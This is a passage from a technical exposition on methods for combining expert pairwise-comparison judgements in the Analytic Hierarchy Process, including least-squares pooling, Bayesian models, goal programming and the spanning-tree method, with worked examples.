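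The equations are linear and add up to 0 = 0, so one is redundant. Only the ratios of weights matter, so the analyst can set one item's y to zero. Csató and Bozóki (2026) explain in *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* that the solution is then unique exactly when the comparisons connect all the items, directly or through other items. They discuss a single matrix, but the same condition applies to a panel's combined answers because the equations do not depend on which expert gave which answer.

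This kind of fit is also used outside the AHP. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) uses it to rank items from the votes of a crowd, and presents it as an extension of the Borda count, a classical voting rule, to voters who have compared only some of the candidates.

### Complete matrices

If all m experts answer every question, every n_ij equals m. Choosing the scale so that the y_i sum to zero turns the left-hand side into m × n × y_i, and the solution is

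y_i = (1/n) × Σ_j [(1/m) × Σ_q b_ij(q)]

The square bracket is the logarithm of the group matrix's entry g_ij, and the outer average runs along its row. The pooled fit therefore gives the row geometric means of the geometric group matrix, which are the AIJ weights. Geometric AIP gives the same weights, as the previous section showed. If the experts have unequal influence, multiplying expert q's squared gaps by r_q gives the same result with the influences included. Aguarón, Escobar and Moreno-Jiménez (2023) prove this general case in *Reducing incompatibility in a local AHP-group decision making context*.

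So if an organisation with complete matrices switched from geometric AIJ to the pooled fit in order to have a single phase, its weights would not change.

### Missing answers

With incomplete matrices the results can differ. Take the expert with weights 4:2:1 who answers everything, and the colleague who answers only a12 = 1. In base-2 logarithms, the answers are 1 and 0 for items 1 and 2, 1 for items 2 and 3, and 2 for items 1 and 3. With y_3 = 0, the equations for items 1 and 2 are

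3y_1 − 2y_2 = 3

−2y_1 + 3y_2 = 0

The solution is y_1 = 1.8 and y_2 = 1.2, which gives weights of 0.514, 0.339 and 0.148. AIJ, with the row geometric mean, gives 0.523, 0.330 and 0.147.

The gap comes from how much each answer counts. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a similar fit for data such as film ratings, where most viewers have rated few of the films. They rewrite the sum over voters as a sum over pairs, using the fact that for any value x,

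Σ_q (b_ij(q) − x)² = n_ij × (b̄_ij − x)² + Σ_q (b_ij(q) − b̄_ij)²

where b̄_ij is the average answer for the pair. The last term does not depend on the weights, so the analyst can ignore it when looking for the minimum. What remains is a fit to the averages in which each average counts n_ij times.

AIJ counts every average once, however many answers it combines. In the example, the averages are 0.5, 1 and 2, which are inconsistent by 0.5. AIJ spreads this difference evenly, changing each average by 1/6. The pooled fit changes the average of two answers by 0.1 and each of the single answers by 0.2.

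This undermines the case for a single phase as such. An analyst can calculate the pooled fit in two phases by averaging the answers to each question and then fitting weights to the averages, as long as she records how many answers each average contains.

The counts can change which item ranks first. If the second expert answers 1/3 instead of 1, AIJ ranks item 1 first, with a weight of 0.445 against 0.405 for item 2, but the pooled fit ranks item 2 first, with 0.430 against 0.420. The group matrix has a CR of 0.08, so it passes the usual test.

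The pooled fit is better justified if every answer is an independent estimate of the same true ratio and all the errors have the same variance. An average of two answers is then more reliable than a single answer, so the fitted weights should stay closer to it. But when experts hold different opinions, their differences are not independent errors, and the pooled fit gives more influence to whoever answers more questions.

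In the earlier case, the second expert answers a12 = 1 and a23 = 1 but skips a13. If the analyst fills in the implied answer of 1, the group's weights are 0.453, 0.320 and 0.227. Without it, the pooled fit gives 0.513, 0.305 and 0.181, which is much closer to the other expert's view. The second expert therefore loses influence by skipping an answer that her other two already imply. When experts represent different interests, the analyst should fill such gaps before fitting or weight the answers so that each expert counts equally.

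### Splitting the misfit

The minimum value of the sum is the total misfit, which measures how far the group's weights are from all the experts' judgements. For complete matrices, it separates exactly into one part due to the experts' inconsistency and another due to their disagreement.

Let y_i(q) be the logarithms of expert q's own weights from the row geometric mean. The gap between an answer and the group's weights has two parts:

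b_ij(q) − (y_i − y_j) = e_ij(q) + (d_i(q) − d_j(q))

Here e_ij(q) = b_ij(q) − (y_i(q) − y_j(q)) is the gap between the expert's answer and her own weights, and d_i(q) = y_i(q) − y_i is the gap between her weights and the group's. Squaring the right-hand side and summing over pairs produces a cross term, which is twice the sum of e_ij(q) × (d_i(q) − d_j(q)). Collecting this sum by item gives

Σ_i d_i(q) × Σ_j e_ij(q)

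The inner sum is zero for every item, because the expert's own weights satisfy the least-squares equations for her own matrix. The cross term therefore disappears, leaving

total misfit = Σ_q Σ_i<j e_ij(q)² + Σ_q Σ_i<j (d_i(q) − d_j(q))²

The first sum measures inconsistency within each expert's judgements, and each expert's share is proportional to her GCI. The second measures disagreement between the experts' weights. Only the second sum depends on the group's weights, so the pooled fit gives the weights closest to the experts' own. On a log scale, these are the averages of the experts' weights, as in geometric AIP.

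*Geometric Compatibility Indexes in a Local AHP-Group Decision Making Context* (Aguarón, Escobar and colleagues, 2022) defines one index for the distance from the experts' matrices to the group's weights and another for the distance from the experts' weights to the group's weights. When the row geometric mean is used to derive the weights, the two indices differ by the experts' average GCI.

Three panels from earlier sections show the use of the split. The misfits are in squared base-2 logarithms, and the typical gap is the root-mean-square gap between an answer and the group's weights, turned back into a ratio:

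| Panel | Total misfit | Inconsistency | Disagreement | Typical gap | Group CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with 8:1:1, 8:8:1 and 1:1:1 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 2.7 times | 0 |
| The two cyclic experts | 60.3 | 60.3 | 0 | 9 times | 0 |
| The cyclic experts and the one who answered 2, 2 and 8 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 7.1 | 6.7 times | 0.005 |

In the panel where the medians conflicted, each expert's three judgements differ from the group's weights of 4:2:1 by one, one and two doublings. Squaring and adding these gives 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 per expert, or 18 for the three experts. All of it is disagreement between experts, because each expert's own judgements are consistent. The two experts with cyclic judgements have the same weights as each other, so their misfit comes entirely from inconsistency within each expert's judgements.

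The split distinguishes a panel that needs to discuss its differences from one whose members need to check their own answers, which the group's CR does not. The analyst can calculate the split just as easily after AIJ.

A large misfit also means that other weights can fit almost as well as the best ones. For complete matrices, replacing the fitted y_i by other values v_i on the same scale adds m × n × Σ_i (v_i − y_i)² to the misfit. For the two experts with weights of 4:2:1 and 1:2:4, giving the items equal weights produces a misfit of 12. The arithmetic mean of the experts' weights puts item 2 last, but raises the misfit only to 12.4.

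Aguarón and colleagues use the pooled weights as a target for groups that have adopted a collective matrix in another way, such as by voting. Their 2023 procedure finds the entry of that matrix for which the adopted weights differ most from the pooled ones, adjusts it within a limit the members set in advance, and then repeats this for other entries. The experts' answers do not change, so the procedure cannot reduce the misfit below that of the pooled fit.

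### Where the conflict goes

After the pooled fit, the conflict between the answers shows up in the residuals, which are the gaps between the answers and the fitted ratios. Readers cannot see the conflict in a report that gives only the weights.

Jiang and colleagues similarly say that rankings need a "certificate of reliability". They use the residual as this certificate, and conclude that no reasonable overall ranking exists if it is large. However, their residual is the gap between the fitted values and the *average* answers. It would be zero for the two cyclic experts and for the panel with a misfit of 18, because both sets of averages are consistent. For an expert panel, the analyst also needs to report how widely the answers to each question vary.

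Their residual is more useful when answers are missing. Suppose four experts answer one question each: a12 = 2, a23 = 2, a34 = 2 and a14 = 1. No expert has contradicted themselves, and the usual check of three items at a time can't be applied because no three items have all their comparisons. But the first three answers imply that item 1 is eight times as important as item 4, while the fourth expert judged them equal. The pooled fit misses each answer by a factor of 1.68. Jiang and colleagues separate conflicts around loops of four or more items from conflicts among three, which can help an analyst tell whether the ranking is unreliable only among closely ranked items or more widely.

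The pooled fit can even reverse an order that every answer supports. Csató and Bozóki describe an incomplete matrix for seven items with eleven comparisons, each favouring the lower-numbered item by the same ratio. Every answer agrees with the order 1-2-3-4-5-6-7, yet the least-squares weights put item 2 above item 1, whatever the ratio. This happens because item 1 is compared only with item 2 and with items 6 and 7, the two at the bottom. If the ratio is 2, item 1 is judged only twice as important as the weakest items, which lowers its weight and leaves item 2's weight 3% higher.

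If eleven experts had each given one of the eleven answers, the pooled fit would give the same result. Each expert would be consistent and all the answers would support one order, but the group's weights would contradict that order. This is a counterexample to the fourth premise of the case against two-phase methods, which is that deriving one set of weights from all the answers together prevents conflict.

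Csató and Bozóki report that another method avoids such reversals for answers of this kind. Before deriving weights, it fills in the missing comparisons so that the worst conflict among any three items is as small as possible, then the next worst, and so on. It works on one matrix, so a panel whose members had answered the same questions would have to merge their answers first, which would turn the single-phase procedure into a two-phase one.

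### Judgements as a list of observations

Statisticians would recognise the pooled fit as a linear regression. *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values* develops this view for problems in which some items, called reference items, have known weights. Each answer is an observation:

ln a_ij(q) = ln w_i − ln w_j + error

Pooling a whole panel's answers in this way is strictly single-phase if the errors have equal or known variances, because it does not require calculating group judgements or individual weights first.

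The regression also gives the uncertainty of the weights. The analyst estimates the error variance by dividing the sum of squared residuals by the number of observations minus the number of unknown weights. This variance is then used to calculate the standard errors of the weights and the probability that one item really outweighs another.

With item 3 as the reference item, the example with the missing answers has four observations and two unknown weights. The residuals are 0.4, −0.6, −0.2 and 0.2 in base-2 logarithms, so the estimated variance is 0.60/2 = 0.30. The difference between y_1 and y_2 is 0.6 with a standard error of 0.35, and the probability that item 1 outweighs item 2 is about 0.89. When the second expert answers 1/3 instead of 1, the probability that item 2 outweighs item 1 is only 0.51. The pooled fit and AIJ then disagree about the winner, but the data are insufficient to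 determine which item it is.

The paper suggests treating items as tied when the probability of their order falls below a chosen threshold. In its seven-item example, two items have weights of 0.187 and 0.176, and the probability that they are in the right order is 0.58. With a threshold of 0.75, both items receive the average weight. This reflects the uncertainty better than ranking them on such a small difference, although the probabilities rely on the assumption that all the errors are independent and normally distributed.

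Experts may also differ in how precisely they judge. The paper proposes giving each expert a separate error variance and weighting each answer by the inverse of that expert's variance. For complete matrices, this is the same as AIJ with each expert's influence inversely proportional to their variance, so the new part is the rule for setting the influences.

Under that rule, if the analyst estimates an expert's variance from how well her answers fit her own weights, a perfectly consistent expert has a variance of zero and unlimited influence. Someone who answers "equal" to every question would overrule everyone whose answers are slightly inconsistent. Estimating the variance from the distance to the group's weights avoids this, but it reduces the influence of dissenters, who may be right.

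### Bayesian models

A Bayesian model can start from the same equation but adds a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst believes about the weights before seeing the answers. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the answers to give a posterior distribution. If the prior is flat and the error variances are known, the posterior is centred on the pooled fit with each answer weighted by the inverse of its variance. An informative prior acts like additional answers. In the missing-answer example, a prior belief that items 1 and 2 are equally important, held with the same confidence as one expert's answer, would reduce the fitted ratio between them from 1.52 to 1.35.

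In 2007, Alfredo Altuzarra, José María Moreno-Jiménez and Manuel Salvador published a Bayesian procedure for AHP panels. It is single-phase in the sense that it estimates a common set of weights from all the judgements together. *My part is bigger than yours* notes that the procedure extends to preferences given as probability distributions rather than single numbers. But Lin, Kou and colleagues point out in *Two-Stage Prioritization Procedure for Multiplicative AHP-Group Decision Making* (2020) that it assumes a consensus among the decision makers.

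That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose two experts have weights of 4:2:1 and two have weights of 1:2:4. A model with one set of weights gives all three items equal importance, which matches no expert's opinion, and the misfit is 24. A model with two groups fits every answer exactly. With a large panel of this kind, the one-group model would produce a narrow posterior, which would be misleading because it would describe the uncertainty of an average between two camps.

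Later work by the same researchers addresses this. *Consensus Building in AHP-Group Decision Making* (Altuzarra, Moreno-Jiménez and Salvador, 2010) uses the experts' matrices to identify zones of agreement and disagreement automatically. *Homogeneous Groups of Actors in an AHP-Local Decision Making Context* (Altuzarra, Gargallo and colleagues, 2019) applies a Bayesian analysis to find groups with similar opinions. These methods examine whether a single set of weights is appropriate at all, so they are not strictly single-phase methods. If a panel may contain opposing camps, this should be examined before fitting one set of weights.

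Lin, Kou and colleagues' method is Bayesian but has two stages. It first revises the individual matrices until they meet limits for consistency and consensus, then estimates the group's weights. The revision formula replaces an answer with a weighted geometric mean of that answer and a prior value based on the expert's own fitted weights. For answers of 2, 2 and 8, one application would change the 8 to about 7.8 and each 2 to about 2.05. These changes are small, but they come from the formula rather than the expert, so the analyst should ask the expert to confirm them.

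### Absolute deviations and goal programming

Squaring the gaps gives extreme answers a lot of influence. An analyst can instead minimise the sum of the absolute gaps, which for a single question gives the median answer. Goal programming offers a way to calculate this for all the questions together. It treats each answer as a goal and introduces two non-negative numbers, u for the amount by which the group's weights fall short of the goal and v for the amount by which they exceed it:

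y_i − y_j + u_ij(q) − v_ij(q) = b_ij(q)

A linear programming solver then finds the weights with the smallest total of all the u and v. *Consensus Building in AHP-Group Decision Making* cites an earlier linear programming method for the group AHP, which Wang and Xu published in 1990.

The price is that the best weights may not be unique. Take the three experts with weights of 8:1:1, 8:8:1 and 1:1:1 again, and let x = y_1 − y_2 and z = y_2 − y_3 in base-2 logarithms. If x and z are both at least zero and x + z is at most 3, the absolute gaps for the three pairs add up to

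(3 + x) + (3 + z) + (6 − x − z) = 12

The total is 12 throughout this triangle and higher everywhere outside it, so every point in the triangle is an equally good answer. The corners are the three experts' own sets of weights. Across the triangle, item 1's weight ranges from 0.33 to 0.80. Least squares gives the centre of the triangle, 4:2:1.

A solver may return one of these solutions without indicating that others exist. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programming, returns a corner of the solution set, so the result would be one expert's opinion rather than a compromise. The analyst should check for alternative solutions and either report the range or state a second rule for choosing among them.

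In return, the method resists exaggeration, as the median does. If the expert with weights 8:1:1 claims 64:1:1 instead, the triangle of best solutions does not change, whereas the least-squares weights move from 4:2:1 to 8:2:1. Another version of goal programming minimises the largest single gap. Its unique solution for the original answers is also 4:2:1, but the exaggeration moves it to 8:1:1. So a reader cannot tell from the term "goal programming" alone whether one extreme answer can dominate the result.

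Fitting absolute gaps to the individual answers is strictly single-phase, because averaging the answers first can change the weights. With squared gaps, averaging first makes no difference if the analyst keeps the counts. Jiang and colleagues also propose a version with absolute gaps, but they fit it to the average answers. For the three experts, the logarithmic averages are 1, 1 and 2, which are consistent, so that version gives 4:2:1 with no ambiguity. With the exaggerating expert's answers it gives 8:2:1, because the averages already include the exaggeration. It can protect the group's weights from a pair whose average is inconsistent with the others, but not from an expert who shifts several averages in a consistent way.

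## The spanning-tree method

The Kyiv researchers' one-phase method splits each expert's answers into the smallest sets that can determine the weights, derives weights from every set, and averages the results, rather than minimising a misfit. Each set is a spanning tree, meaning n − 1 comparisons that link all n items without forming a loop. Vitaliy Tsyganok first published the idea in Ukrainian in 2000, and Siraj, Mikhailov and Keane arrived at it independently in 2012. For complete matrices, the basic version gives the same weights as geometric AIJ or AIP. A later version rates the trees and gives different weights from the basic one.

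### One tree, step by step

Lundy, Siraj and Greco (2017), in *The mathematical equivalence of the "spanning tree" and row geometric mean*, illustrate the method with this matrix from one person:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Item 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 6/5 | 2 |
| Item 3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1 | 3 |
| Item 4 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |

One of its trees is the chain a12 = 3, a23 = 6/5 and a34 = 3. Multiplying along the chain gives the other three comparisons: a13 = 3.6, a24 = 3.6 and a14 = 10.8. The expert's answers to these were 2, 2 and 6, but they are not used in this tree. The rebuilt matrix is always consistent, because comparisons that form no loop cannot conflict.

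The weights are proportional to any column of the rebuilt matrix. The first column is 1, 0.333, 0.278 and 0.093, which gives weights of 0.587, 0.196, 0.163 and 0.054. (Tsyganok and colleagues print a formula that takes the weights from a row, which would give their reciprocals.) The analyst repeats this for every tree in every expert's matrix and averages the resulting weights, normally with a geometric mean.

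A complete matrix for n items contains n^(n−2) spanning trees, by Cayley's theorem. That is 3 trees for three items, 16 for four and 1,296 for six.

The 16 trees in this example give only five different sets of weights. Five of the six answers fit weights of 6:2:3:1 exactly. The exception is a23, which is 6/5 where those weights require 2/3. The eight trees that leave out a23 all give 6:2:3:1, which puts item 3 ahead of item 2. The eight that include it put item 2 ahead of item 3. The rescaled geometric mean of the weights from all 16 trees is 0.504, 0.195, 0.218 and 0.084, which puts item 3 ahead of item 2.

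### The equivalence proofs

The row geometric mean gives exactly the same four weights. Lundy and her co-authors proved that the weights match for every complete matrix, and the four-item case shows the main idea.

Take any two items i and j, and call the others k and l. Every tree connects i and j by exactly one route. Eight of the 16 trees use the direct comparison a_ij. Three go through k alone, three through l alone, and two through both, one in each order. Multiplying the two long routes together gives

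(a_ik × a_kl × a_lj) × (a_il × a_lk × a_kj) = (a_ik × a_kj) × (a_il × a_lj)

because a_kl × a_lk = 1. The two long routes therefore have the same effect as one more short route through k and one more through l. In total, the direct comparison counts eight times and each short route four times. The row geometric mean counts them in the same 2:1 proportion.

For items 2 and 3 in the example, the direct answer is 6/5, and the route through item 1 and the route through item 4 both give 2/3. The combined ratio is √(6/5 × 2/3) = 0.894, whichever method the analyst uses.

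With n items, each comparison belongs to 2n^(n−3) trees, or 2/n of the total. Once the long routes have cancelled in this way, the remaining trees divide equally among the other n − 2 items.

An incomplete matrix lacks this symmetry and has no row formula to compare with, so Bozóki and Tsyganok (2017) needed a different proof. In *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean*, they showed that the geometric mean over all trees gives the logarithmic least-squares weights for any matrix whose comparisons connect all the items.

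Their proof swaps one comparison at a time. Suppose a tree lacks the expert's comparison of items i and k. The tree still connects them by a route that starts with a comparison of i and another item, h. Replacing that first comparison with the missing one produces a second tree. In logarithms, the first tree implies a value for b_ik, and the second implies a value for b_ih. These two values add up to b_ik + b_ih, the sum of the expert's own answers, because the rest of the route appears once in each direction and cancels. Every missing comparison at item i has exactly one such partner. The implied comparisons at each item, averaged over all the trees, therefore have the same total as the expert's answers, which is the least-squares condition.

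One of their examples has four items and every comparison except a14, which leaves eight trees. Averaging over these gives

y_1 − y_4 = (b_12 + b_24 + b_13 + b_34)/2

The answer b_23 drops out because one tree uses it in one direction and another tree uses it in the other.

The tree method therefore handles missing answers correctly without anyone filling them in. If the expert in the first example had skipped a23, all eight remaining trees would give 6:2:3:1. Lundy and her co-authors warn that simply taking the geometric mean of the answers present in each row would give the wrong weights. Item 2 would then have 0.357 of item 1's weight, although the five answers are fully consistent and imply 0.333. Least squares also avoids this mistake, so the tree method's advantage here is over careless use of the row formula, not over the pooled fit.

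### Whether the method is one-phase

Taking a geometric mean in stages gives the same result as taking it all at once. Averaging the weights from one expert's trees gives that expert's row geometric means, and averaging these across the panel is AIP. The basic spanning-tree method is therefore geometric AIP with a less direct calculation of each expert's weights. With complete matrices, every expert contributes the same number of trees and so has equal influence. AIJ, AIP, the pooled fit and the spanning-tree method then all give the same weights.

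"One-phase" is therefore a poor name for the method, because it derives weights first and merges them afterwards. Averaging all the trees together skips the step of calculating each expert's weights, but it gives the same result as calculating those weights and then merging them.

The method shares a limitation with AIP, which requires every expert to supply at least one spanning tree. When three experts each supply one link in a chain of four items, no expert's matrix contains a tree, so the method has nothing to average. Tsyganok and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every expert supplies at least one tree.

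Trees that combine answers from different experts would remove this limitation. The swapping proof still works if two experts' answers to the same question count as separate comparisons, so the average over these mixed trees would equal the pooled fit. That version would better fit the name "one-phase", but it would require many more trees. Three experts with complete matrices for four items produce 48 single-expert trees, but 432 trees if each tree can mix experts' answers.

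### What a skipped answer costs

With incomplete matrices, experts no longer have equal influence, because each counts in proportion to the number of trees in their matrix. Since every comparison belongs to 2/n of the trees, an expert who skips one answer loses half of them with four items and a third with six. For four items, the effect is:

| Answers given | Trees | Influence alongside one colleague who answers everything |
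|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 50% |
| 5 | 8 | 33% |
| 4 | 3 or 4 | 16% or 20% |
| 3, linking all items | 1 | 6% |

Suppose one expert answers according to the weights 8:4:2:1, and another judges all four items equal. If both answer all six questions, the group's weights are 0.391, 0.276, 0.195 and 0.138. If the second expert skips a14, the weights become 0.439, 0.277, 0.174 and 0.110. Skipping it halves her vote relative to her colleague's, even though the group loses no information about her opinion, since her other five answers already imply that items 1 and 4 are equal.

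The pooled fit also moves towards the first expert in this case, and gives item 1 a weight of 0.441. But it keeps the ratio between items 2 and 3 at 1.41, the same as if the second expert had answered every question. The tree method raises that ratio to 1.59, so skipping the question about items 1 and 4 reduces her influence over items 2 and 3, which she did compare.

Tsyganok and colleagues intend the number of trees to affect an expert's influence, because they treat completeness as a sign of competence. That is defensible if people skip the questions they can't answer. However, the penalty is disproportionate, since an expert who gives five-sixths of the answers counts half as much as one who gives them all. The method would also penalise experts if the organiser had asked them only some of the questions to save time. In their worked example, each of the three experts skips one comparison,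 so all have eight trees and the imbalance does not appear.

An analyst can fix this by averaging each expert's trees first and then giving the experts whatever influence seems right. This procedure is ordinary AIP with least-squares weights.

### Rating the trees

The Kyiv researchers no longer recommend counting all trees equally. In their modified method, each tree has a rating that depends on the expert's competence, the detail of the answer scale, and how well the tree agrees with the panel's answers. Kadenko and colleagues give this formula for comparing a tree from expert k with the matrix of expert l:

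R = (c_k × c_l × s_tree × s_l) / ln(D + e − 1)

Here c_k and c_l are the two experts' competence values, which the analyst sets in advance. The terms s_tree and s_l measure how detailed the scales are. Each is the geometric mean of log2 N over the comparisons in the tree or in expert l's matrix, where N is the number of grades on the scale used for a comparison. D measures the misfit between the tree's rebuilt matrix and expert l's matrix. It is the product, over all pairs of items, of the factors by which the two matrices differ. If they match perfectly, D is 1 and the denominator is ln e = 1. The logarithm keeps the ratings within about one order of magnitude, so that no tree becomes negligible.

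The analyst compares every tree with every expert's matrix, including the one it came from, and each comparison gives the tree a rating. Comparing a tree with its own matrix tests that expert's consistency, and comparing it with the others tests compatibility between experts. The tree's share in the final geometric mean is the sum of its ratings divided by the sum of all trees' ratings.

In the published example, three equally competent experts compare four items using scales of different detail, which the researchers converted to a common scale. One tree from the second expert consists of a12 = 7½, a13 = 8⅙ and a24 = 3½. It implies that item 1 is 26¼ times as important as item 4, although this expert's direct answer was 8½. Compared with the first expert's matrix, the tree has D = 93, so the denominator is 4.55. The scale terms are 2.07 and 2.61, and the rating is 1.19. A tree with the same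 scales and a perfect fit would have a rating of 5.42.

Kadenko and Tsyganok (2019), in *Comparing Efficiency of Expert Data Aggregation Methods*, report the results for all the trees:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ratings | 0.590 | 0.244 | 0.114 | 0.052 |
| With ratings | 0.564 | 0.263 | 0.121 | 0.052 |

The row geometric means of the three matrices reproduce the first row to within 0.0003, as the equivalence theorem requires. Most of the change in the second row is in items 1 and 2. The second expert's weights make item 1 about 4.7 times as important as item 2, compared with 1.8 and 1.7 times for the other two experts. The ratings reduce the group's ratio from 2.42 to 2.14, closer to the other two experts' ratios.

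The ratings are easiest to interpret when every expert is perfectly consistent, because all of an expert's trees then give the same weights and the ratings can change only how much each expert counts. For example, two experts might have weights of 4:2:1 and a third 1:2:4, with all three equally competent and using the same scale. Between the third expert and either of the others, D is 4 × 4 × 16 = 256, so the rating is 0.18, compared with 1 for experts who agree. Adding up the ratings gives the third expert 24% of the influence instead of 33%. This changes the group's weights from 0.413, 0.327 and 0.260 to 0.459, 0.319 and 0.222.

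A panel estimating a real quantity may want the ratings to reduce the influence of experts who disagree with the rest, because an answer far from everyone else's is often a mistake. But an expert who is right when the majority is wrong also loses influence. The ratings are even harder to justify when experts represent different interests, because people then lose influence for disagreeing. Kadenko and colleagues see a particular use for the ratings when comparisons come from published documents, because nobody can ask the source to revise them.

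### Tests of accuracy and stability

Kadenko and Tsyganok tested both versions on questions with known answers. In 18 sessions, people compared seven figures by the number of coloured pixels in each. The researchers then formed all 816 possible groups of three from the 18 sets of answers and calculated each group's weights with and without ratings. They measured error by dividing the difference between each figure's calculated and true weights by the true weight, then averaging over the seven figures.

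| Error across the 816 groups | Without ratings | With ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.127 | 0.130 |
| Lowest | 0.017 | 0.029 |
| Highest | 0.380 | 0.384 |

The version without ratings, which is equivalent to the standard row geometric mean, did slightly better on all three measures than the version with ratings, which was meant to improve on it. The difference is too small to prove that ratings do harm. The 816 groups all reuse the same 18 sessions, with each session appearing in 136 groups, so they provide far less evidence than 816 independent groups would. The participants also all used the same scale and were assumed to be equally competent, so the experiment tested only the part of the rating that depends on fit.

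Kadenko and Tsyganok draw no firm conclusion from these figures. They argue that accuracy on real answers is the wrong test, because an accurate result confirms only that the experts were accurate. This is unconvincing because both versions received the same answers, so any difference in error must come from the method. More usefully, they explain the mixed results by arguing that the ratings tend to help when most comparisons are accurate, and to hurt when most are wrong but agree with one another. An analyst who doesn't know the true weights can't tell which situation applies.

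They prefer simulation, where the ratings do better. The approach goes back to Tsyganok's *Investigation of the aggregation effectiveness of expert estimates* (2010). The researcher chooses true weights, builds the consistent matrix and changes each entry by up to a fixed percentage. A genetic algorithm then searches for the errors that push any weight furthest from its true value, by repeatedly combining and altering the most damaging matrices found so far. A method is better on this test if its largest deviation is smaller. The modified tree method was more stable than the row geometric mean, and therefore more stable than the basic tree method.

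These simulations measure worst-case error, whereas the pixel experiment measured typical error. A method can limit worst-case error and still be less accurate on average. The published results also cover only single experts, mostly answering in differences rather than ratios. With only one expert, the simulations cannot test whether reducing a dissenter's influence helps. For panels, the only direct evidence is the 816 groups, where the ratings brought no improvement.

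Kadenko and colleagues also acknowledge that the genetic algorithm may miss the worst case, and that the experiments do not show that the modified method is more accurate for every set of judgements.

### Cost and tree length

The number of trees grows very quickly with the number of items. A complete matrix has 16,807 trees for seven items, about 4.8 million for nine and 100 million for ten. Lundy and colleagues consider full enumeration acceptable for fewer than nine items. Bozóki and Tsyganok point out that solving a single system of linear equations gives the least-squares weights. This gives the same answer faster, unless the matrix has very few trees.

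Kadenko and colleagues hope to save time by using only some of the trees. They sort the trees by diameter, which is the number of comparisons on the longest route between two items. A star, in which one item is compared with all the others, has a diameter of 2, and a chain of n items has a diameter of n − 1. Longer routes can accumulate more error. In their five-item example, a chain of four comparisons determines the ratio between its two end items. If two of the answers are 10% too high and the other two 10% too low, the implied ratio can be 49% too high.

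In early experiments, trees with diameters of 2 and 3 gave almost the same weights as full enumeration. Without ratings, the analyst needs only the n stars, which are the trees of diameter 2. Each star corresponds to one column of the matrix, and the geometric mean of the weights from all n stars is exactly the row geometric mean. For seven items, seven stars therefore give the same weights as all 16,807 trees.

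Long trees also add less error to the basic method than their individual errors suggest. Suppose seven items are compared and each answer may be wrong by a factor of up to 1.1. A ratio from a chain can then be wrong by a factor of up to 1.1^6 = 1.77, and one from a star by up to 1.1² = 1.21. Averaging over all trees lowers the limit to 1.1^(12/7) = 1.18, because the middle parts of the long routes cancel. Leaving out the long trees may still help with incomplete matrices or with ratings, where the cancellation is less regular.

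The sorting rule needs a correction. Kadenko and colleagues identify each tree by its Prüfer sequence, a code of n − 2 item numbers, and take the diameter to be one more than the number of different items in the code. The code contains every item that has more than one comparison in the tree, but these items do not always lie on a single route, so the rule can fail when there are seven or more items. For example, if a central item has three neighbours and each neighbour has one further item attached, the code contains four different items and the rule gives 5, but the longest route has only four comparisons.

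### Sampling trees

An analyst who wants only the average weights of a complete matrix does not need to list the trees. Listing them shows how much the weights vary from tree to tree, which the row geometric mean does not show. In *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees*, Greco, Siraj and Lundy keep this variation instead of averaging the weights, and treat each tree as one of several mindsets that the same person may hold.

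The first example is Saaty's choice between three schools on six criteria. Picking one tree from the criteria matrix and one from each of the six matrices comparing the schools gives 944,784 combinations. School A beats school B in 51% of them, although the usual calculation with row geometric means puts B ahead by 0.38 to 0.37. The choice between A and B is therefore very close.

For larger problems, they draw trees at random with a random walk that makes every tree equally likely. Estimating such percentages to within one point with 99% confidence takes 16,641 draws, whatever the size of the problem. In a case study on rural telecommunications with 21.7 billion combinations, samples of 20,000 were enough. Row geometric means ranked satellite links above microwave links, with weights of 29.8% and 28.4%, but microwave links ranked higher in 51% of the sampled combinations.

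Greco and colleagues call these percentages probabilities, which is misleading if readers take them as the chance that a preference is genuine. In the four-item example, half the trees put item 2 ahead of item 3 because of a single answer, although the other five answers agree on the opposite order. With four items, the direct comparison of two items always determines their ratio in half the trees, however strongly the other answers contradict it. The percentages describe how the answers conflict, and treating them as degrees of belief would need a further argument.

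Tsyganok and Mulesa (2026), in *Combinatorial and Sampling Approaches to Determining the Priority Vector*, again estimate an average, using random trees. Their procedure draws trees from one matrix, derives weights that sum to 1 from each tree, and keeps a running mean and variance for every item. It stops when the confidence interval around each mean is narrow enough. They have not yet published experiments comparing it with full enumeration.

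Their average is arithmetic, so the equivalence with the row geometric mean does not hold for ratio judgements. (It does hold for an arithmetic mean when experts judge differences instead of ratios and the analyst fixes one item's score at zero in every tree.) For the four-item matrix, the arithmetic mean over all 16 trees is 0.501, 0.196, 0.219 and 0.084, which is close to the geometric result. The choice of mean can matter more for a panel. If every expert is perfectly consistent, all of an expert's trees give the same weights, so arithmetic averaging over trees is the same as arithmetic AIP, which put item 2 last for the experts with weights of 4:2:1 and 1:2:4. Sampling more trees would not help, because it would only estimate the arithmetic mean more precisely.

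The stopping rule also needs care with small samples. Tsyganok and Mulesa allow the initial sample to contain as few as two trees. If both happen to give the same weights, the estimated variance is zero, so the procedure stops at once and the result appears perfectly precise. For the four-item matrix, this would happen in about a third of runs. Estimating item 1's weight to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 90 draws, more than five times the number of trees in the matrix. Sampling is useful only when there are too many trees to list, and even then an analyst who is content with the geometric mean can solve the linear equations instead.

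## Asking experts to revise their judgements

Before asking an expert to reconsider an answer, the analyst needs to know which expert to ask, about which comparison, and whether the answer looks too high or too low. CR doesn't provide this information, because it is one number for a whole matrix. Kadenko (2014), in *Consistency Improvement in Combinatory Spanning Tree Enumeration Method*, criticises CR and CI for this, and notes that Saaty's advice for a failing matrix was only to revise the judgements and reconsider the problem.

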